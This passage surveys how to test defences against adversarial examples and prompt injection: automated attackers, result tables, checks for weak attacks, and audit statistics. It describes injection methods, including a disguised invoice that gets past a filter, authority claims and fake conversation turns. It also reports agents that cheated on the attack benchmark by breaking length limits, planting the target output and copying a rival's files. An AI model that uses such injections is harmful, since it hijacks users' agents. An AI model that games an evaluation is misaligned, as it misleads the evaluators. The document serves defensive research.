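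A benchmark could turn this into a rule. The testers would set a minimum effort for every defence in advance, such as five days of an expert's time, and stop early only if they clearly broke the defence. They would call an unbroken defence a survivor only if they had tried at least two different kinds of attack, more computation no longer helped, and they could explain why the attacks failed on the remaining inputs. Otherwise they would list the result as unresolved. Quick checks for signs of a weak attack can help them decide where to look next.

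### What a survivor can claim

When a defence survives, its designers can report who attacked it, what the attackers knew, how long they spent and what they tried. This evidence doesn't show that the defence is better than one that the study left out or one that received less attention.

A claim of robustness becomes stronger when other people try to break the defence and fail. Adversarial training with PGD kept 47% robust accuracy in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. Two years later, Croce and Hein's four attacks left an early model of this kind at 44.04%. A drop of about three points after new attacks is good evidence that most of the original robustness was real.

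When a defence survives a test, its designers also have to describe that test. In the Gemini experiment, the model that compared each response with the user's request let through only 3.0% of attacks, and the warning let through 10.8%. Shi and colleagues think that both defences may have done well partly because the test was simple, since the attacker needed only one extra action from the agent. An attack spread over several actions might work better. The warning also told Gemini not to reveal private information, which would get in the way of a user who wanted it to send their passport number to an airline.

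## Automating adaptive attacks across many defences

A deep study takes a long time mainly because an expert has to devise a separate attack for each defence. If a program could do this, a benchmark could attack dozens of defences adaptively, and its designer would no longer have to choose between breadth and depth. Several groups have built such programs. They save a great deal of expert time, but some of the attacks they find are much weaker than the best known attacks on the same defences.

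### Searching through known attack parts

Experts tend to reuse the same tricks when they adapt an attack to an image-classifier defence. They change the loss function, remove a layer that spoils the gradient, or average over the defence's randomness. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, put these tricks into a library and built a tool, A³, that searches for the best combination:

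1. Run a standard attack on modified copies of the network, each with a layer removed or its gradient approximated, and keep the copy that is most useful to the attacker. The altered images still have to fool the original network.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack method, settings and loss function on 100 images. Keep the best 16, double the number of images, keep the best 4, double again, and keep the best one.
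3. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and repeat step 2 on the rest until there are three attacks.

In tests on 24 defences, A³ reduced robust accuracy to 3 to 51 percentage points below the AutoAttack result for ten of them and to about the same level as AutoAttack for the other 14. The searches took about eight days in total on one consumer GPU, far less time than an expert would need to study 24 defences.

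The largest drop was for a defence that rejects suspicious images. It had 77.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 39.54% under the three attacks that A³ chose, and 26.87% when A³ could choose eight. The designers' own adaptive attack had reduced it to 31.6%.

A³ did slightly worse than Tramèr and colleagues on two defences they had broken. It left k-Winners-Take-All with 2.31% robust accuracy, compared with 0.16% for their attack, but Yao and colleagues had removed the method known to work from A³ to see whether its other parts could replace it. Against the defence "Turning a weakness into a strength", A³ left 3.07%, compared with 0%.

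The amount of computation still mattered a lot. Yao and colleagues normally let each attack run for at most 3 seconds per image. Another version of k-Winners-Take-All, tested with changes of up to 4 steps per colour value, kept 63.56% robust accuracy under this limit but only 17.70% when they allowed 30 seconds. With the longer limit, the search took 26 hours instead of 3, and running the finished attack took 38 hours instead of less than 2. A benchmark that gave every defence the shorter time would have listed this one as strong.

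The search also covers only the techniques in the library. Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack and to use the tool for the trial and error.

### Rewriting prompt injections automatically

Prompt injections are harder to break into parts, because almost any wording might work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, have a language model write them instead. The attacker controls one piece of text that an agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, and wants the agent to take a particular action. The program then runs this loop:

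1. Collect some injections from existing attacks and count how many user requests each one hijacks.
2. Show the five most successful injections to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ask it why they worked or failed and what kind of defence might be present.
3. Ask it for one new injection, which may improve on an earlier one, combine two, or try another style.
4. Run the defended agent on every user request that involves this text, count the successes, and add the result to the list.
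5. After six rounds, keep the best of the new injections.

The attacker never learns which defence is running and sees only the number of successes. Each injection must also work for several user requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on agents running on five models, using 389 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack.

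| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | AutoDojo success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Adds a warning to everything the agent reads | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
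| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Allows only actions that fit a policy made from the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions and checks departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and controls where data can go | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
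| ROPE | Blocks actions whose sensitive details come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

In several rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one because the rules required a newly written injection even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate. By that measure, PIGuard drops from joint first place under the static attack to sixth of the ten.

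One example shows why PIGuard did so badly. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker has added text to the bill. The static attack adds a message addressed to the AI assistant, telling it to send money to the attacker. PIGuard deletes most of this message. AutoDojo's version looks like part of an ordinary invoice, with a small verification fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard finds no sentence that looks like an instruction, and the agent pays the attacker.

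This kind of attack works best when the user lets a document decide what the agent does. AutoDojo got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, and 17.3% of the time when the request spelled everything out. Only 24 of the 389 combinations used the open-ended kind of request, so a benchmark with more of them would have shown a higher overall attack success rate against PIGuard.

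#### The defences that held up

The four defences that restrict the agent's actions did best, holding both attacks to success rates of 8.2% or less. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 66.7%. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion much less.

Progent's advantage disappeared on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. The agent completed 46.7% of these without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing new policies.

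There are reasons to be cautious about these four results. To save money, AutoDojo developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper language model inside each defence, then measured success with GPT-4o, so the attacks were fitted to slightly different defences from the ones in the table. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also helped to design ROPE. CaMeL and ROPE control where the details of an action come from, so rewording an injection is unlikely to defeat them. An attacker would instead look for a mistake in their policies, and AutoDojo's loop is not built to search for one.

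### Two defences at three depths

PIGuard and ProtectAI both delete suspicious text, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both in their deeper study. The table compares the results, and lower figures are better for the defence.

| Attack | Agent's model and tasks | PIGuard | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 28.0% | 15.4% |
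| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 14.8% | 19.1% |
| AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo | 71% | 90% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard looks better than ProtectAI under the static attack but worse under AutoDojo. PIGuard is ahead again in the deepest test, by Nasr and colleagues. This is not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish that a moderately deep benchmark can rank defences in the wrong order. The models differ, and Nasr and colleagues' attackers knew which defence they faced and could use its internal scores.

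The middle rows suggest that depth is only part of the explanation, since the defences' order also changes with the tasks and the model while the attack stays the same. Even the 28.0% comes mostly from one group of tasks. In the banking cases, AutoDojo succeeded 56.3% of the time against PIGuard and 22.2% against ProtectAI. PIGuard did better in the Slack cases, where AutoDojo succeeded 15.2% of the time against it and 22.9% against ProtectAI. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

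Running more rounds of the same loop did not bring the success rate close to 71%. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Ma and colleagues also gave the language model the reason each injection had failed and the score PIGuard had given it. Success fell to 23.4%, because the model's new injections were aimed mainly at getting past the filter and were less persuasive to the agent. Nasr and colleagues' higher figures may come from a better search, an easier target model or human help, and these experiments cannot separate the three.

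### Agents that invent attacks

AutoDojo's language model writes the text of an attack, whereas *Claudini* (2026) has coding agents write the algorithm that searches for the text. Each agent started with a library of 33 published methods, their scores, and a program for testing new methods with a fixed amount of computation. The agent proposed a method, coded it, checked its score and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

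All of these methods need full access to the model. They look for a short string of characters that, added to a prompt, makes the model produce a chosen output. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The best published method fooled this model on 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests that the agent had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran the whole process twice, and its best methods reached 75% and 80%.

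The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agents' best methods succeeded on all 50 test prompts, while the best published method, after careful tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their methods on other models and with random text as the goal, so they had not simply fitted the methods to this defence. But the attack only had to make the model print one word, which is easier than making an agent misuse its tools.

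Search strings of this kind had looked unpromising before these results. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable. According to Ma and colleagues, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) likewise found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that using a language model to search for injections worked better than GCG, the standard gradient attack. A weak result from a gradient attack may therefore depend more on the version used than on the defence.

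The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. When Claude started with only GCG, its best error score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library (lower is better). Such agents are therefore likely to be most useful against defences that resemble ones people have already attacked. In the 2025 results from *AutoAdvExBench*, agents broke only a minority of the image defences implemented in ordinary research code.

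The agents also cheated. One lengthened the attack string beyond the limit and searched through random seeds to improve its score. Another, running on GPT-5.5, noticed that it could put the desired output in the starting text, and later copied from a competing agent's files. The researchers caught this by reading the code and testing on new prompts. A benchmark that uses such agents needs the same checks, or it will count some violations of the threat model as breaks.

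### Many attempts of many kinds

An automated attack can succeed often with only a few tricks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attacker that works through a catalogue of 132 ways to write an injection, such as faking an error message or switching languages. It tries the benchmark's own injection first and then one of each kind. It rewrites each failure up to three times, using another model's explanation of what went wrong, and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. A second version skips the catalogue and rewrites the benchmark's own injection up to 600 times.

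They compared both with three recent attackers on an undefended agent running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Two of the three need preparation, because Climbing the Hill trains a language model to write injections and PIMiner builds a library of strategies. The success rates cover the three groups of AgentDojo tasks that AutoDojo supports, and the last column counts how many of the catalogue's broad techniques worked at least once.

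| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 24.6% | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 73.6% | 31 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one injection | 86.9% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 96.9% | 21 |

Damianakis and Psounis tried to give every attacker the same total computation, but AutoDojo got about three times the intended amount. In Ma and colleagues' own comparison, AutoDojo had beaten four earlier attacks on most defences, so newer attacks can quickly outperform the one a benchmark uses.

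The most successful attacker was also one of the most repetitive. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections claimed some kind of authority. A defence that learned to ignore such claims might do very well against this attacker but remain vulnerable to other techniques, which is the shared blind spot described in the earlier survivor model.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test that shows how large such a blind spot can be. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, making the injection look like a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could also use this technique but evidently did not use it enough.

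### Where automated attacks add little

*APEX* (2026) proposes a defence that checks each action against a record of what the user authorised. Its designers also tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo tasks, with an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They found that it improved little on the original attack, so they left these results out of their adaptive tests.

Ma and colleagues got a similar result with the same model when it had no defence. The static attack succeeded 22.6% of the time and AutoDojo, the adaptive attack, 16.5%. But AutoDojo did clearly better against some defences, raising attack success from 0.0% to 10.5% with PIGuard and from 2.3% to 14.7% with DataFilter. How much an adaptive attack improves on a static one against an undefended agent is therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth running against a defended one.

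*APEX* found a much larger effect when it adapted AutoDojo to Agent Security Bench, another set of agent tasks. With up to four rounds of rewriting, attack success rose from 41% to 86.25% without a defence, from 12.5% to 29.5% with MELON, and from 10.75% to 26.25% with CaMeL. With APEX, it stayed at 0% across all 400 cases. This is encouraging for APEX, but its own designers ran the test. They also ranked candidate injections first by whether the agent still finished the user's task and only then by whether the attack succeeded, which an attacker who cared only about success would not do.

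Defences are also hard to compare on models that resist injections by themselves. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoDojo succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with or without a defence, so the results give almost no indication of which defence is best. Newer attackers do not solve this. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis broke 6 of 97 scenarios with up to 529 attempts each, while the single static injection had already broken 4. These are good results for the models, but comparing defences requires either a stronger attack or a weaker model, and rankings on a weaker model may not carry over to the stronger one.

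Some of the defences that restrict actions also held up in a second study, though the test was light. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on the undefended Qwen agent and replayed each one once against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. In the 351 scenarios that all three support, 7.7% succeeded again against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. They did not adapt the injections to the defences, and adapted injections would probably succeed more often.

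### What still has to be paid for

Automation removes most of the labour of designing attacks, which was the part of the budget that grew with every extra defence, but the computation remains. If AutoDojo runs each of the 389 combinations once per round, six rounds take about 2,300 agent runs for each defence and model, compared with 389 for the static attack. Ten defences and five models would take about 117,000 runs. A well-funded group can afford this, and it is less than Shi and colleagues spent on a single adaptive attack on Gemini. But Ma and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so they gave up error bars to get both breadth and some depth.

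Attacking an open model on one's own hardware can take fairly little compute. AutoPI's full search made about 305,000 attempts in about 96 GPU-hours. It stops working on a scenario after the first success, so a search against a defence that blocked every attack would make about 500,000 attempts. That would take roughly 160 GPU-hours at the same speed, plus the time to run the defence. Testing fifteen such defences would take about 100 GPU-days, which is within reach of many university groups and would cost much less than 15 weeks of an expert's time.

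An automated attack targets whichever version of a defence it is given, so someone still has to get each defence working properly. Two of these studies got different results for CaMeL, though both used its released code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo. In Ma and colleagues' test, the agent completed 22 of 57 ordinary tasks. In the *APEX* test, which added 40 tasks from another group, it completed 74 of 97. Even if those 74 included all 40 added tasks, it completed at least 34 of the original 57. The agents without a defence did almost equally well in the two studies, so the teams probably set up CaMeL differently.

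### Will defences be fitted to the automated attack?

Once a benchmark adopts an automated attacker, designers can test a defence against it during development and stop when the defence passes. The attacker would then become another fixed test. Ma and colleagues reply that AutoDojo runs again on every new defence and adapts to it, so the attacker always moves last.

They are right that this is better than reusing old injections. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of the attacks saved from the previous model but did much worse against newly optimised ones. The injections that Ma and colleagues have published will therefore stop being a useful test long before the loop does.

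But the loop suggests the same five styles of injection to the language model each time, and it stops after six rounds. A designer could make a defence that handles those five styles and little else. Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which adding automated attacks based on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

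Some evidence from image classifiers points the other way. Yao and colleagues ran A³ on five of the top defences on RobustBench, which ranks defences by how well they withstand AutoAttack. A³ lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points, though its wider search should have exposed them if their designers had merely fitted them to AutoAttack. However, all five used adversarial training, and the best attacks A³ found were variations on one already in AutoAttack, so the two tests were not very different.

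*Claudini* argues that any new defence should survive attacks devised by agents before anyone believes its claims. This is a reasonable entry requirement, because failure is informative whoever designed the defence. Passing becomes weaker evidence as more designers practise on the same attacker. A benchmark can slow this by changing the language model and the suggested styles with each release, rerunning older defences after each change, and keeping some styles private. It should also report which techniques the attacker tried on each defence, since a success rate of 5% means little if every attempt was a variation on the same technique.

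## Screening many defences and testing some further

Automated attacks make deep tests easier to run, but testers may still have the resources to deep-test only ten of a benchmark's 40 defences. In a staged design, they run a light test on every defence and a deep test on a subset. The light-test scores alone are often a poor guide for choosing that subset.

If readers only want to know which defence is best, the testers can run deep tests in order of light score, starting with the highest. A deep test that includes the light attacks can lower a defence's score but cannot raise it. Suppose the five highest light scores are 70%, 65%, 60%, 50% and 45%, and deep tests reduce the first three to 20%, 55% and 48%. The testers can then stop, because the second defence scored 55% and no untested defence can score above 50%.

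This takes longer when many of the high scores are wrong, and it reveals little about lower-ranked defences. Testers who want to find the misleading scores, or to learn how inflated the scores are in general, have to choose which defences to test in a different way.

### Predicting which scores will fall

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, looked for signs in a light test that a score would fall in a deeper one. They used 42 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They added a simple classifier to each encoder, trained it to sort photographs into 100 classes, and attacked the combined model with PGD.

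The light test used 10 steps and the deep test 200. According to the paper's main text, this raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. An appendix gives the same two figures as the range for a single encoder, but the main text's account seems more likely, because 20 times as many steps should take about 20 times as long and the increase was 19-fold.

The encoder ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of the images it had got right before the attack correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 encoders, accuracy after 10 steps did not predict the later fall. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 1 would mean that they put the encoders in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated.

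#### How drift works

Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in data that the light test had already produced. An image's margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for the closest rival, and the attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. Drift measures how much more the 10-step attack achieves than a single large step:

drift = (margin drop after 10 steps − margin drop after 1 step) / predicted drop

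The predicted drop is the largest fall in the margin, as estimated from the gradient at the original image. Dividing by it allows a fair comparison between classifiers whose scores are on different scales.

Suppose two images each have a margin of 6 and a predicted drop of 4. Ten steps lower both margins by 5, so both images are still classified correctly and count equally towards robust accuracy. But a single step lowered the first margin by 4.8 and the second by only 3, so the drifts are 0.05 and 0.5. On the second image, changing direction between steps helped the attack lower the margin much further, and more steps may well lower it again.

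An encoder's drift is the median over its images. This drift had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later fall, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95 after allowing for similarities between related encoders. The correlation was +0.882 on 11 encoders held back for checking.

Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points in the deep test. The table shows how many of these 17 the testers would have found with a limited number of deep tests.

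| Deep tests | Chosen by highest drift | Chosen by highest light score | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 21 | 15 | 9 | 8.5 |

With 11 deep tests, every encoder that drift picked was fragile. Choosing the highest light scores did about as well as choosing at random.

#### What drift may miss

These were ordinary pretrained encoders with no defences. Huang and colleagues also tried four encoders that other researchers had made robust, but none lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, so there was no drop to predict. They leave a broader test of adversarially trained encoders to later work.

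Both stages also used the same kind of attack, so the study shows only that drift predicts the effect of running PGD for longer. Drift might have flagged Ensemble Diversity, which lost most of its apparent robustness to a longer PGD attack. It would be less likely to flag k-Winners-Take-All, because ten times as many steps barely helped the attack on that defence. Drift cannot be calculated when the gradient is zero, because the predicted drop is then zero too.

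A benchmark whose deep test is just a longer run of PGD may not need a predictor, since 41 GPU-hours is less than two days on one GPU. A predictor would be much more valuable if the deep test took an expert a week, but the study does not show that drift can predict the results of such a test.

### Checking whether the attack was too weak

Testers can also look for evidence that the light attack failed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. These checks take much less work than designing a new attack, so testers can run them on every defence and give deep tests to those that look suspicious.

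#### Planting an adversarial example

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which caught 11 of 13 weak evaluations, gives the attack a problem that is known to have a solution. For a typical image classifier, it works like this:

1. Take a test image and make random variants of it, some well inside the permitted limit on changes and at least one exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the variants at the limit in one class, and the original image and the other variants in a second class.
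3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. Each variant at the limit is now an adversarial example that the testers know about.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and see whether it finds this adversarial example or another one.
5. Repeat with many images. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.

The testers also try about as many random changes as the attack has steps. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack passes if it then does much better than random changes.

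For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the original attack succeeded on only 4% of the modified networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network was still changing during the attack. They fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then succeeded on all the modified networks, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

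Defences that detect and reject suspicious images need a second version of the test, because an attack might pass the first without accounting for the detector. In the second version, the attack must find an altered image that the detector rejects. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

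The test missed two of the 13 flawed evaluations. In one, the attack itself worked, but the designers had set it to move away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

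Four attacks that broke their defences also failed the test, though they were probably not the strongest attacks possible. A verified break still counts even if the attack behind it fails the test, so a benchmark should use the test only to question defences that survived attack.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the planted-example test on a defence that combines a network's predictions for an image at several resolutions. The defence merited serious attention because it had done well against AutoAttack and because attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, which is common in robust models. But the original attack passed the test on only 60% of images. An attack adapted to the defence reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

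Zhang and colleagues overstated the break in the first version of their report because a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. A staged benchmark could require this check for every deep test.

The same idea works for language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), researchers tried up to a million short pieces of text on GPT-2, an early language model, until they found one that made it produce an unusual word. They then ran two leading attacks of the time to find any text with the same effect. The attacks succeeded in 11.1% and 3.1% of cases, and in only 30.6% and 9.5% when allowed ten times as much text. Both attacks had also mostly failed to make chatbots produce toxic language, but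 because they usually missed text that was known to exist, that failure was poor evidence that the chatbots were robust.

Nasr and colleagues' comparison of people with automated search can serve as a newer test of this kind, because people found a working prompt injection in every scenario and automated search failed in nearly a third of them. A benchmark could run its automated attacker on scenarios like these before treating its failures elsewhere as evidence that a defence works.

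#### Warning signs during the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six signs of failure to look for in the records of a gradient-based attack, and suggests a remedy for each.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Approximate the part of the network responsible |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more | Average the gradient over many nearby points |
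| The attack found a successful change but returned a later one that failed | Return the best change found |
| The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss function |

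They repeated the flawed evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and every one triggered at least one warning. The defences' robust accuracy had ranged from 32% to 95%, and fixing the problems reduced it to 9% or less. One of the seven, Deep Neural Rejection, had not been broken before, and its robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%. Sound evaluations of an undefended model and an adversarially trained one triggered no warnings.

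The third sign is especially important for a broad benchmark. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of four popular libraries, including CleverHans. In one evaluation, PGD found successful changes for 33% of the images and then discarded them. Using this code for every defence could have inflated many of a benchmark's scores.

The warnings can also show that a repaired attack is still too weak. The fixes reduced k-Winners-Take-All's robust accuracy to 9%, but two of the warnings still appeared on some images. Tramèr and colleagues' attack had already reduced that accuracy almost to zero.

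Some of the warnings are probably false alarms. Pintor and colleagues tested six well-regarded robust models, and all six showed the last sign, which appears if an attack without limits fails on even one of ten images. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For each of the five models from RobustBench, the attack failed on two to five of the ten images. Stronger attacks have barely lowered the scores of the best RobustBench models, so a deep test of these five would probably have found little. The sixth model looks more suspicious because it had 90% robust accuracy and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images.

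Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of warnings doesn't show that a defence is robust either. Researchers had often treated passing an older list of five signs as proof that a defence was not just disrupting the gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### Why some deep tests should be random

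If testers audit only the defences that look suspicious, they never find out how often the others have misleading scores. They should therefore run some of the deep tests on defences drawn at random. These random audits can reveal problems that no warning sign covers, and they let testers correct the benchmark's average.

Suppose 40 defences have an average robust accuracy of 45% in the light test. The testers draw 8 at random for deep tests, and their scores fall by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The corrected average for all 40 is

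45% − 20 points = 25%

The standard error depends on how much the falls vary:

(12 / √8) × √(1 − 8/40) ≈ 3.8 points

The second factor reduces the error because the testers already know the falls for 8 of the 40 defences. With so few audits, the 95% interval is still wide, from about 16% to 34%, but it excludes the original 45%.

Statisticians have used this method since the 1970s, under the name "difference estimator". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it to machine learning as a way to correct a model's predictions with a small number of reliable measurements. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference and the difference estimator use the same formula to estimate an average.

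The testers could average only the 8 deep scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 7.9 points, about twice as large as when the light scores are used too. The light scores help here because a defence's light score is correlated with its deep score. If the two were unrelated, subtracting the average fall could give a less precise answer than using the deep scores alone. Mozer describes a version of the formula that gives the light scores less weight when they predict poorly.

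The corrected average does not show how strong any particular defence is. A defence with a light score of 60% might have a true score of 60% or 5%, so subtracting 20 points from every score would be a mistake. The 25% is also only an estimate of the average that the deep test would have given on all 40 defences, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

Applying the same correction to every defence can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose half of the 40 use adversarial training and half clean the image first, and both groups average 45% in the light test. If the true falls are 10 points for the first group and 30 for the second, their corrected averages should be 35% and 15%. Subtracting the overall average fall of 20 points from both would put both at 25%. Mozer shows that more audits do not remove this kind of error. The testers have to audit some defences in each group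 and correct each group separately.

To correct the average score, testers also have to keep attacking a defence after it has clearly failed, because they need to know how far its score falls. If they only want to estimate how many defences hold up, they can stop once a defence breaks, and they need to audit only those that survived the light test. For example, if 20 of 40 defences survive the light test and audits of 8 randomly chosen survivors break 6, about 5 of the 40 would survive the deep test.

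#### Using audits of suspicious defences

Audits of defences chosen because they look suspicious can't correct the average in the same way. Suppose that 8 of the 40 defences look suspicious and their scores would fall by 44 points each, while the scores of the other 32 would fall by 14. The average fall is still 20 points. If the testers audit only the 8 suspicious defences and subtract their average fall from the average for all 40, they get a corrected average of 1% instead of 25%. This error grows as the warning signs become better indicators of inflated scores.

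Testers can favour suspicious defences and still correct the average if they choose at random with known probabilities. They then weight each audited defence by one divided by its chance of selection. With 8 audits, they might draw 4 of the 8 suspicious defences and 4 of the other 32. Each suspicious defence had a 1 in 2 chance and so counts twice, while each of the others had a 1 in 8 chance and counts eight times. The estimated average fall is

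(4 × 44 × 2 + 4 × 14 × 8) / 40 = 20 points

which is correct. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use it to decide which items are worth measuring carefully. They make an item's chance of selection proportional to the expected size of the error in its cheap measurement. For a benchmark, this would mean auditing a defence more often when its light score seems likely to fall a long way.

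The method doesn't work if some defences have no chance of selection, and very small chances are risky too. Suppose the testers give a defence a 1 in 50 chance because it looks safe, then select it and find that its score falls by 60 points. That drop counts 50 times, which alone lowers the corrected average of the 40 defences by 75 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor estimates of which items are doubtful can make the results very noisy. Warning signs for weak attacks are far from perfect, so a benchmark should give every defence a reasonable chance of an audit.

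With enough money for 16 deep tests, the testers could audit all 8 suspicious defences and 8 drawn at random from the other 32. They would find out which of the suspicious scores were wrong, and could still correct the average for all 40 by counting each suspicious defence once and each randomly drawn one four times. They should make the draw in public and keep any drawn defence that turns out to be hard to attack, since the hardest ones may have the most misleading scores.
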